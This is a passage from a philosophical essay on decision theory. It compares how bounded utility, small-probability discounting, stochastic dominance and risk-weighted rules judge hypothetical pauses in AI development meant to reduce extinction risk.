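The scale also gives people very different weight depending on when they are born. If a long future is assured, the death of a child born next year counts for almost nothing, while the death of a sibling born last year counts in full. A general theory of rational choice does not justify such a sharp difference. That would take a moral argument, perhaps that we owe more to people who already exist.

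### What a limit costs

Both kinds of limit lead to extreme caution about very good outcomes. Suppose humanity could either have 10<sup>16</sup> lives for certain or toss a fair coin for 10<sup>52</sup> lives on heads and 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> on tails. On the scale with a limit on the total, the coin toss has the lower expected utility, because the gain on heads is worth less than the 60% of lives lost on tails.

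In a more striking case from Beckstead and Thomas, a coin toss gives you 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could raise the prize to 10<sup>80</sup> years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> years brings your utility close enough to its limit, you should refuse. The odds are even, so a dislike of tiny probabilities cannot explain the refusal.

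A bounded utility function also favors some odd long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that past generations covered up a terrible history. Its government can give a modest benefit to everyone if the accepted history is true, or to a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. The second policy may have the higher expected utility, even though the conspiracy theory is very unlikely, because benefits add little utility to a world that has always been wonderful.

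A related problem is that the right choice can depend on how much value exists in places the choice does not affect. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could become trivial because many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

The same problem can reverse the verdict on a pause, so a government would need to know about distant lives it can't affect before deciding whether to slow AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI goes well and humanity then dies out early, so the required reduction is again about 6 in 10<sup>5</sup> and the one-in-a-million pause fails. Now suppose a distant galaxy contains 10<sup>16</sup> good lives whatever we do. Total utility is then close to its limit even if humanity dies out, so the deaths from delay hardly count in any outcome. The utility of human survival also shrinks, but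 by a smaller factor. The required reduction therefore falls to about 4 in 10<sup>8</sup>, and the one-in-a-million pause passes.

Forethought tries to reduce this dependence with a view on which distant lives lower the value of ours only if they contain very similar experiences. Value rises almost in proportion to welfare until near-copies become extremely common, which makes the view much more plausible in ordinary cases. But if 10<sup>16</sup> human lives would be varied enough to stay far below the limit, the view agrees closely with expected value and supports the one-in-a-million pause. A limit high enough to avoid strange results may be too high to weaken the argument from the size of the future. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) leaves open how theories of this general kind should assess existential risk when large populations exist elsewhere.

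A lower limit on utility may be even harder to accept, because once the world contains enough suffering, adding more hardly reduces utility. Forethought gives an example in which the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can take an action that adds one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If utility has a lower limit and the full universe contains enough suffering, you should take the action. Forethought considers this treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against its own view.

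### How the three pauses fare

The required reductions below assume 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if humanity survives, with *K* at a trillion where the limit applies to the total.

| | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | One-in-a-million pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk reduction | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Required with no limit | 6 in 10<sup>9</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>8</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>8</sup> |
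| Required with a limit on the total, deaths counted only where humanity survives | 6 in 10<sup>13</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>12</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Required with a limit on the total, deaths also counted in full at a 10% risk of extinction | 6 in 10<sup>6</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>5</sup> | 6 in 10<sup>5</sup> |
| Required with a limit on future people only | 0.07 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

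The one-year pause passes easily in every row. The ten-year pause also passes in every row, but only narrowly when the limit applies only to future people's value. In that case, a limit below 6.6 times the present population would rule it out.

The one-in-a-million pause fails if future people can count for at most ten times the present population. If the limit is instead on the total, the pause passes when a long future is virtually certain, but with *K* at a trillion lives, any realistic doubt about that defeats it. With *K* at a quadrillion lives, the pause passes as long as a long future is likely, even if every death counts in full. Neither the St Petersburg game nor the axioms of expected utility theory give a reason to prefer a trillion to a quadrillion.

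## Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to resist a long shot is to treat the smallest probabilities as zero, rather than limit the utility of the largest prizes. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St Petersburg game, proposed this in a letter of 1714, writing that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). Someone who ignores results with a chance below one in 10,000 counts only the game's first 13 results. Each is worth one life in expectation, so they value the game at about 13 lives instead of infinitely many.

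Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, wanted a definite value for the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game whose total depends on the order in which we add its gains and losses. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, worried that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". Smith thinks a rational person may ignore small probabilities, while Monton thinks they must. On Smith's view, one government could refuse the one-in-a-million pause and another could accept it, and both could be rational.

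### Four versions of the rule

The rule has several versions, which agree about simple long shots but disagree about small changes in the odds. Suppose that a machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and you ignore anything with a chance below 3%. You can choose between two options:

| Number drawn | 1–50 | 51 | 52–100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $50.50 |
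| Option B | $100 | $100 | $0 | $51 |

Option B gives a slightly better chance of the $100, while option A adds 50 cents whatever happens.

- State discounting ignores unlikely states of the world. The machine has only a 1% chance of drawing 51, so you ignore that case. Option A pays more in all the others, so you choose A.
- Outcome discounting ignores prizes that are unlikely overall. Every prize here has a chance of at least 49%, so you ignore nothing and choose B.
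- Tail discounting trims the best 3% and the worst 3% of each option's results. This leaves option A with 47 good results out of 94 and option B with 48, so you choose B.
- Quantile discounting lines up each option's hundred results from worst to best and compares them rank by rank. Option A is better at 99 ranks and option B only at the fiftieth. One rank in a hundred is too narrow a range to count, so you choose A, and would do so however large the prize was.

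All four versions would refuse to pay a dollar for a ticket that wins a million dollars on a single number.

### Applying the rule to a pause

The one-in-a-million pause resembles option B, because it slightly improves the odds of something that is already likely. If the risk of extinction is 10% without the pause, there are three cases:

| | Extinction either way (9.9999%) | Only the pause prevents extinction (0.0001%) | Survival either way (90%) |
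|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | Extinction | Extinction | Survival |
| Pause | Extinction | Survival, with up to 620 million deaths from delay | Survival, with up to 620 million deaths from delay |

With a threshold of 0.01%, state discounting ignores the middle column. The only effect of the pause that remains is lost lives, so the case for it fails. Outcome discounting ignores nothing, because extinction and survival are both far more likely than 0.01%. Tail discounting removes a little of the probability of extinction from the bottom of each option and a little of the probability of survival from the top, which leaves the difference between the options almost unchanged. Tarsney concludes that tail discounting is just as fanatical as expected value reasoning about such small changes in probability.

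Quantile discounting implies that we should not pause. If we rank the possible results from worst to best, going ahead is better across the top 90% of the range, and the pause is better across only a millionth of it.

| Rule, with a 0.01% threshold | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | One-in-a-million pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| State discounting | Passes | Passes if survival is worth over 62 billion lives | Fails |
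| Outcome or tail discounting | Passes | Passes if survival is worth over 62 billion lives | Passes if survival is worth over 620 trillion lives |
| Quantile discounting | Passes | Passes if survival is worth over 62 billion lives | Fails |

The one-year and ten-year pauses change the risk by far more than 0.01%, so every version leaves them to ordinary expected value reasoning.

Even where the one-in-a-million pause can still pass, its supporters can no longer appeal to a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of a future with 10<sup>52</sup> lives, because outcome and tail discounting both exclude it. If they rely on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> lives instead, the pause passes only if they give that future a chance of more than about 6%. But if they give the future with 10<sup>52</sup> lives a 1% chance, as Bostrom does for the sake of argument, that chance is well above the discounting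 threshold and the pause passes easily.

Tail discounting would matter more if AI were much safer. If the risk of extinction were below 0.01%, tail discounting would exclude extinction entirely, and even eliminating all of the risk would favor a pause only if the options were otherwise equally good. The median AI researcher's estimate is 5%, which is 500 times that threshold.

The two rejections are less secure than they look. The pause might prevent extinction in 3.0001% of cases and cause it in another 3%. The net reduction in extinction risk is still one in a million, but neither case is unlikely enough to be ignored under state discounting. The pause then passes if survival is worth more than 620 trillion lives.

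Quantile discounting still rejects the pause in that example, because it depends only on the overall probability of each result. But the example assumes that we know how large the future will be. Suppose instead that a surviving humanity could have anything from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> lives, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, a slightly higher chance of survival then puts a slightly larger future at almost every rank. At the midpoint of the outcomes in which humanity survives, about 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the gain is around 150 billion lives, far more than the 620 million lost. The pause is better across nearly two-thirds of the range, so quantile discounting no longer rejects it.

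### Where should the threshold be?

People have proposed enormously different thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37, which he thought would worry nobody. Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row.

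The next table applies these thresholds to the change each decision-maker can make to extinction risk. The campaigner raises the chance of a pause by one in a million.

| Who acts, and for which pause | Change in extinction risk | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, one-year | 1 in 10 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Government, ten-year | 1 in 100 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
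| Government, one-in-a-million | 1 in a million | Too small | Too small | Counts |
| Campaigner, one-year | 1 in 10 million | Too small | Too small | Counts |
| Campaigner, ten-year | 1 in 100 million | Too small | Too small | Counts |
| Campaigner, one-in-a-million | 1 in a trillion | Too small | Too small | Counts |

Any threshold low enough to allow a campaigner to work for the ten-year pause is too low to rule out a government's one-in-a-million pause, because the campaigner's effect on the risk is a hundred times smaller. Under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, campaigning for the one-year pause also counts as achieving nothing, although it saves about 758 people now alive in expectation. Monton's threshold avoids this, but is so low that it would exclude only the most extreme arguments, such as the one that relies on a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of securing a vast future.

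Buffon's and Condorcet's reasons are also weak when applied to governments. A man of 56 may ignore his chance of dying today because he can do little about it, but that does not show that removing the risk would be worth nothing. The same daily chance also adds up to about 3.6% over a year, enough to make many people write a will. People wear seatbelts too, although any one journey is very unlikely to end in a crash. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical but explains the habit by the larger overall risk it reduces. On this account, the habit does not show that we should make arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds.

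Monton thinks that each person can choose their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds this plausible for private decisions but less so for judging which option is morally better. A minister deciding about 620 million deaths needs a better reason for choosing a threshold than personal preference.

Any sharp threshold also gives strange results for probabilities near it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that under tail discounting, a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it. Under state discounting with Buffon's threshold, if 10<sup>16</sup> lives were at stake, a pause that lowered the risk by 0.011 percentage points could justify about a trillion deaths, while one that lowered it by 0.009 points could not justify even one. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might soften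 the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. This would remove the sudden jump, but a government would still not know whether one in a million falls above or below the threshold.

### How finely should we divide the possibilities?

We can make any state unlikely by describing it in enough detail. "Humanity survives" may have a 90% chance, but "humanity survives and the first treaty inspector is called Maria" has a much smaller one. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that rules for ignoring improbable states inevitably depend on how we divide the possibilities into states.

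Kosonen considers the natural solution of separating possibilities only if they differ in value, so that the inspector's name makes no difference. But futures with different numbers of people do differ in value, and any exact number of future lives is extremely unlikely, while extinction is a single outcome with a 10% chance. Outcome discounting would then ignore every future in which humanity survives and treat extinction as certain, whether we pause or not. We could group futures of similar size, but then the verdict might depend on how we grouped them.

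Outcome discounting can also prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In an example of Kosonen's, the threshold is again 3%:

| Number drawn | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Ticket B pays at least as much as ticket A on every number, and more if the machine draws 50. But outcome discounting means ignoring the $100 prize on both tickets. Ticket A then pays $10 on 50 of the remaining 99 numbers, worth about $5.05. Ticket B pays $10 on 49 of the remaining 98, worth $5, so someone following the rule would choose ticket A.

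Monton would add a rule against choosing an option that another one dominates in this way. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this does not help when one option almost dominates another. If ticket B cost a cent, for example, it would no longer be at least as good as ticket A on every number, but it would still be a much better ticket. Tail discounting values the two original tickets equally after trimming, and the discarded results can break the tie in favour of ticket B. With the one-cent price, there would be no tie, and tail discounting would choose ticket A. Tail discounting also allows the one-in-a-million pause, so it offers little to critics of that pause.

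### Preferences that go in circles

State discounting gives the right answer about those two tickets but can rank three options in a circle. In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 2% and another number is drawn from 1 to 100. The first ticket pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. The second always pays $10. The third pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

The first ticket is better than the second, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is large enough to count. The second is better than the third, which has only a 1% chance of paying $1,000. But the third is better than the first. When we compare these two, the numbers 1 and 2 give different pairs of results, so each is a separate state with a 1% chance, and we ignore both. On every other number, the third ticket pays a dollar more.

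We could avoid the circle by dividing the states once, for all three tickets together. The second ticket then ranks highest. But without the third ticket, the first ranks above the second, so the choice between two options depends on whether a third is available. A government using this rule might change its mind about a pause because of an alternative policy it would never adopt.

As Tarsney's argument against broad anti-fanaticism implies, quantile discounting also leads to cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either reaches verdicts much like a fanatic's or produces cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not avoid this dilemma. For example, tail discounting can support the one-in-a-million pause much as expected value reasoning does, while quantile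 discounting can reject it only by accepting cyclic preferences in other cases.

### Paying to avoid a later choice

Even without cyclic preferences, someone who ignores small probabilities may pay for something they could have had for free. According to Kosonen, this happens because a chance can be large enough to count by itself but too small to count as part of a longer gamble.

Suppose a government has a one-in-200 chance of persuading its rivals to join the ten-year pause, which would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Before the talks begin, the chance that they will succeed and the pause will then prevent extinction is 0.005%. State discounting with a threshold of 0.01% ignores that benefit but still counts the one-in-200 chance of a delay that loses up to 620 million lives, so the government would prefer never to pause. If the talks succeeded, the chance that the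 pause would prevent extinction would rise to 1%, and state discounting could then favour pausing. Because the government can foresee this, it might spend money now on a law that forbids the pause, even though it could get the same result for free by choosing not to pause later.

In 2016, Isaacs raised a related objection about repeated choices. Smith and Monton replied that we should judge similar choices together, which works well when someone faces a long series of small risks. Kosonen notes that this reply can't be used when the problem comes from mixing gambles, and the government in the example faces only one pause. It could avoid the expense by deciding now to decline the pause and sticking to that decision. But when the time came to choose, it would have to decline a pause that its own rule then supports.

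### Many small risks

Small risks can also combine into a large one. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has only a negligible chance of being hit, so shooting seems better for everybody, even though the bullet will very probably hit someone.

The same could happen with AI. If each of 1,000 new models added a 0.005% risk of extinction, a regulator with a threshold of 0.01% would ignore every one of them, even though the total risk would be almost 5%. A critic who calls a one-in-a-million reduction negligible therefore has to explain why companies shouldn't be allowed to keep adding risks of the same size.

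Some philosophers avoid the problem by measuring risk differently. On the "normic" theory, a risk depends on how abnormal the feared event would be, rather than how probable it is. Martin Smith (2026) argues in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a revised version of the theory can partly answer the objection that risks add up. Those who ignore risks because they are improbable must instead judge them as a group.

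Grouping has its own drawback. It makes what a person ought to do depend on what people elsewhere can do, even if that person cannot influence them. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If only one defence system exists and it has a negligible chance of working, its operator should not bother to fire. If there are enough such systems to make success likely, every operator should fire, even though each system's chance of stopping the asteroid may be no greater than before.

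A government would find it hard to decide what belongs in the group. The one-in-a-million pause is negligible by itself under Buffon's threshold, but a hundred independent safety measures of that size would lower the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is enough to count. If the government treats the pause as one of those measures, it can't dismiss the benefit as too small and has to weigh it against up to 620 million deaths.

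## Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

Expected value reasoning, bounded utility and the rules for ignoring small probabilities give different answers about the one-in-a-million pause. But most of them satisfy a weaker principle, stochastic dominance, and Tarsney argues that this principle alone can require us to choose some long shots. If Tarsney is right, a person who rejects fanaticism may still have to support a pause that looks like a long shot.

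### A principle that few theories reject

A dominant option gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates this with two tickets for a single toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1 | $0 | 50% | 0% |
| Ticket B | $0 | $2 | 50% | 50% |

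Ticket B stochastically dominates ticket A because, for any sum of money, ticket B is at least as likely to pay that much or more. This is true even though ticket A pays more if the coin lands heads. It is hard to see a reason to choose ticket A.

Expected utility theory, with or without a limit on utility, forbids choosing a dominated option, as do its best-known rivals. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, allowed such choices, which is largely why a revised version replaced it. Outcome discounting also allows them, and this is one of the main objections to it.

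The principle is so widely accepted partly because it requires so little. It does not even require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. It also does not settle whether to pause AI. Suppose the one-year pause lowers the risk of extinction from 15% to 5%, raising humanity's chance of surviving from 85% to 95%. Only going ahead gives any chance, in this case 85%, of surviving without deaths from delay. Neither option therefore dominates, and the same is true of the two longer pauses.

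### How unrelated uncertainty can settle a choice

Someone choosing a pension fund cares about their total wealth at retirement, which also depends on their house and other savings. Similarly, if you make a moral choice based on how much value the whole universe contains, your choice affects only part of the total. Background uncertainty is uncertainty about the rest, such as how good life was for people and animals now dead, or whether anyone lives in distant galaxies.

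Adding the same unknown amount to both options can change whether one stochastically dominates the other. For example, suppose the options are to do nothing or to take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. The gamble saves half a life in expectation. Suppose also that the value of everything else, measured in lives, is most likely to be zero, and that each value is 10% less likely than the value one life closer to zero.

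| Total value of at least | Do nothing, no background | Gamble, no background | Do nothing, with background | Gamble, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100% | 100% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 18.4% | 19.6% |

Without the background, neither option dominates. With it, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given level, including those not in the table. For example, losing a life brings the total below zero only if the background is exactly zero. Saving two lives raises a negative total to at least zero if the background is −1 or −2, and those two cases together are 1.71 times as likely as zero. So the gamble raises the total to at least zero more often than it lowers it below zero.

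This works because the probabilities fall slowly. If the probability halved with each further life, the two helpful cases would together be only 0.75 times as likely as the harmful one, and the gamble would not dominate. Spreading the same curve over a wider range would fix this. A bell curve would fail however widely it was spread, because its probabilities fall ever more steeply towards the ends, and the gamble always does worse at some very low level. Tarsney therefore requires that the probabilities never fall by more than some fixed percentage per step, a condition we can call heavy tails.

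His first result is that if the background has heavy tails and covers a wide enough range, the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, independently proved that for any two gambles with different averages, some background makes the one with the higher average dominant. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, they construct such a background with a standard deviation of $3,525, which is no larger than many people's uncertainty about their job or the price of their house. A bell curve makes up 99% of this background, and the remaining 1% supplies the heavy tails. They also show that heavy tails are necessary for the result.

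*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) shows that when a gamble competes with a sure payoff, a heavy tail on the bad side of the background uncertainty is enough for a higher expected value to guarantee stochastic dominance. When both options are gambles, as pausing AI and going ahead are, the tail on the good side must be heavy as well.

### Why some long shots remain optional

Tarsney's second result limits the first. For any fixed amount of background uncertainty, a long shot whose chance of success is small enough never becomes dominant, however large the prize.

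A long shot with a one-in-a-million chance of success raises the chance of reaching any given level of value by at most one in a million. A sure gain of ten lives raises that chance by the probability that the background value falls short of the level by ten lives or fewer. If that probability is above one in a million for some level, the long shot is less likely than the sure gain to reach that level, however large its prize.

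How likely the background is to fall just short depends on how widely it is spread. Tarsney measures this by the interquartile range, the distance between the value that the background has a 25% chance of falling below and the value that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. If *p* is the long shot's chance of success, *s* the sure payoff in lives and *R* the interquartile range, the long shot dominates when roughly

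*p* > *s* / *R*.

If the sure payoff is ten lives and the range is a billion, the threshold is about one in 100 million. For Tarsney's two example curves, the exact threshold is about 1.4 times this ratio if the range is much larger than the sure payoff and the prize is much larger than the range.

The formula does not include the size of the prize. Once a prize is far larger than the range, making it larger has almost no effect, so describing a bigger future is not enough to make dominance require us to accept a long shot. In the argument that relied on a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of a future with 10<sup>52</sup> lives, the range would have to be about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> lives before dominance required anyone to accept 620 million deaths for that chance.

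Tarsney also compares modest gambles with extreme ones. Suppose you are 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero, and a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble has positive expected value when the chance of winning is above 25%, and dominance requires taking it above about 25.2%. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the gamble has positive expected value above 0.025%, but dominance requires taking it only above 0.3%. Between 0.025% and 0.3%, you can refuse the gamble without violating dominance.

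### A $3,500 donation

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney applies the rule to a donor who could either give $3,500 to a good public health charity, enough to save about one life, or spend it on reducing the risk of extinction.

Tarsney uses two estimates of what the money could achieve. The cautious one is based on the superforecasters' 1% risk of extinction. Tarsney assumes that a tenth of that risk comes from biotechnology and that $250 billion would remove 1% of the biotechnology risk. Under the optimistic estimate, $100 billion would lower the total risk by one percentage point. Tarsney then assigns a 1% chance to humanity achieving most of its potential if it survives.

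| | Cautious estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in extinction risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Chance that the donation secures a vast future | 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| Range needed for the donation to dominate saving one life | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> lives | 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> lives |

Tarsney's figures imply a background range of roughly 10<sup>14</sup> lives, which lies between the two. So dominance requires the donor to try to reduce extinction risk under the optimistic estimate but not under the cautious one. Tarsney thinks the requirement very probably holds, because even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate raises the chance of success to 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, just above the threshold.

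That conclusion depends on counting animals. *Exceeding Expectations* suggested a billion lives as a conservative minimum for the range. With that figure, the threshold for one life is one in a billion, nearly 300 times even the optimistic chance of success, so the donor may save the life.

Even the larger range does not support every precaution. You might conceivably be carrying an unknown germ that could end humanity. If the future is large enough, maximizing expected value could require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance probably would not require this, because the chance is so small compared with the sacrifice.

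### Applying the rule to a pause

A government deciding about AI faces a much larger certain loss than a donor does. Suppose that the range is a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) lives and that survival has a 1% chance of leading to Bostrom's future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. The sure gain from going ahead is the number of lives that would be lost because of the pause.

| | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | One-in-a-million pause |
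|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the pause secures the vast future | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Threshold | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Does dominance require it? | Yes | No, it falls short by a factor of 6 | No, it falls short by a factor of 62,000 |

The one-year pause would pass the stochastic dominance test even if we left out the vast future. In expectation, it would save far more people now alive than would die because of it, and both numbers are tiny compared with a background range of a trillion lives. When the stakes are that small relative to the background uncertainty, stochastic dominance closely follows expected value.

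These losses are hundreds of millions of times larger than the donor's, but the formula still applies at a range of a trillion lives, which is about 1,600 times the loss from the longer pauses. The deaths from delay count only if humanity survives, so they are not quite a certain loss, but allowing for this lowers the thresholds by at most about 15% and changes none of the verdicts. At a range of a billion lives, the formula no longer applies to the two longer pauses, because their loss of 620 million is more than half the range. Tarsney's second result covers losses of any size, and it implies that a long shot at this range needs at least about a 20% chance of success, which neither pause comes close to having.

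The next table keeps the 1% chance of a vast future and varies the range. "Optional" means that dominance alone permits either choice, though a further rule such as expected value may decide between them.

| Range of background value | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | One-in-a-million pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>9</sup> lives | Required, narrowly | Optional | Optional |
| 10<sup>12</sup> lives | Required | Optional | Optional |
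| 10<sup>14</sup> lives | Required | Required | Optional |
| 10<sup>17</sup> lives | Required | Required | Required, narrowly |

In the first row, the one-year pause passes because it gives people alive today a 10% better chance of surviving, which is above the threshold of about 6% to 9%. With the range that Tarsney's donation example implies, dominance requires the ten-year pause too but leaves the one-in-a-million pause optional.

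For a pause justified by the vast future, the range has to exceed the break-even stake divided by the chance of that future. For the ten-year pause, that is 62 billion divided by 0.01, or 6.2 trillion lives. If the chance of a vast future were 10% instead of 1%, a range of a trillion lives would be enough.

A pause can also be dominant if the future is only moderately large. The calculation so far gives survival no value beyond a 1% chance of something immense. Suppose instead that survival would certainly be worth 100 billion lives, or about nine more centuries at 100 million births a year. The ten-year pause then saves a billion lives in expectation and loses at most 620 million. Both numbers are small compared with a background range of a trillion lives, so the pause becomes dominant. This is a much better argument for the pause than the remote chance of 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

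The same mathematics can favour going ahead. If survival is worth only about 8.2 billion lives, as Barnett thinks, the ten-year pause saves 82 million lives in expectation, so going ahead dominates when the background uncertainty has a range of a trillion lives. Background uncertainty strengthens the case for whichever option has the higher expected value, but it does not determine how much survival is worth.

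### Who has to accept the argument?

Anyone who wants the universe to contain as much value as possible has to take the argument seriously, even if their utility is bounded. Someone with bounded utility still prefers more value to less, so they should never prefer a dominated option. This is why adding a distant galaxy full of good lives could lead them to favour the one-in-a-million pause.

But the argument assumes that value is impartial and additive, so that a life lost in London counts the same as one in another galaxy, and the values of all lives add up. Many people think that a government should give priority to its own citizens, or to people now alive. On these views there is far less background uncertainty, because far fewer lives count. Tarsney rightly replies that even someone who cares only about their own village is very uncertain about its future, compared with the stakes of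 most everyday choices, but the stakes are much higher in a decision that could lead to 620 million deaths. People who care mainly about the difference their own actions make, rather than about how much value the world contains, can ignore the background altogether.

The argument also needs heavy tails, which Tarsney defends in two main ways. First, with thinner tails, we would have to be more and more confident, as the numbers grew, that the universe contains one enormous total rather than another that differs by a single life, and nobody has evidence for such fine distinctions. Second, if we are unsure which probability curve is right, giving any credence to a heavy-tailed one is enough, because that curve accounts for nearly all the probability at the far ends.

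These are good reasons, but similar uncertainty about humanity's own future poses a problem for the dominance argument. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for the future's value that has no expected value at all. Tarsney's results apply to options with finitely many possible payoffs. They show how background uncertainty can make an option with higher expected value stochastically dominant, but if Wilkinson is right, no option has a higher expected value. Tarsney thinks the most serious objection is that the universe may be infinite, and admits having little to say about it.

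The background must also be independent of the choice and its results, which is doubtful for AI. How much value the past contained depends partly on whether fish had experiences that mattered. That may depend on what consciousness is, which also affects how much value a future of digital minds would have. If the values of the past and the future are linked in this way, we cannot treat the past as independent noise added to both options, and the theorems don't apply as they stand.

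### Should ancient fish decide AI policy?

Even if all these assumptions hold, the conclusion is strange. Tarsney estimates that more than 10<sup>21</sup> vertebrates have lived on Earth. If each counts for one ten-thousandth of a human, their lives together count for as much as 10<sup>17</sup> human lives, and we do not know whether they were good or bad on balance. Uncertainty that large would make the one-in-a-million pause rationally required. So a government might have to accept up to 620 million deaths because it was very unsure about the welfare of prehistoric fish, but could refuse if it were fairly sure.

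*Tiny probabilities of great value* calls it very odd that uncertainty about Kepler-186f, a planet some 500 light-years away, could affect which option we should choose here. Wilkinson used similar cases against anti-fanatics, but the oddity counts equally against an argument that relies on such uncertainty affecting our choices.

Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. He can have 100 happy years for certain, or a 10% chance of 1,500 and otherwise none. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will later give him a random number of extra years, happy or unhappy, probably in the thousands. The safe option then gives him only a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives him about 50.2%. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so he should clearly take it. Tarsney thinks that someone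 who cares impartially about all welfare is in the same position, with the rest of the universe in place of the box.

The story shows why background uncertainty can be a reason to take a risk. But the years from the box are Methuselah's own, so they can make up for the years he loses by gambling, whereas nothing that happened to prehistoric fish can compensate a person who dies during a pause. A strict utilitarian will reply that this makes no difference, because only the total matters. Someone who disagrees can accept stochastic dominance and Tarsney's proofs and still deny that a government should rank its options by the total value of the universe.

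## Risk-averse and worst-case rules

Many people support slowing AI because they would give up a possible gain to avoid a disaster. This caution seems like the opposite of fanaticism. Expected value reasoning doesn't allow for it, because that reasoning weights every outcome by its probability alone. Risk-averse and worst-case rules give bad outcomes extra weight, but they favour a pause less reliably than we might expect.

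### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known of these rules, risk-weighted expected utility, in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. List an option's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance of getting at least *u*<sub>i</sub>. The option's value is

*u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*p*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*p*<sub>3</sub>)(*u*<sub>3</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *r*(*p*<sub>n</sub>)(*u*<sub>n</sub> − *u*<sub>n−1</sub>).

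We start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The function *r* expresses a person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability, so the person is risk-averse.

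In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, the gamble is worth only 0.5<sup>2</sup> × 100 = 25, so she takes the 49. Bounded utility could explain that choice only if the hundredth species pleased her less than the first.

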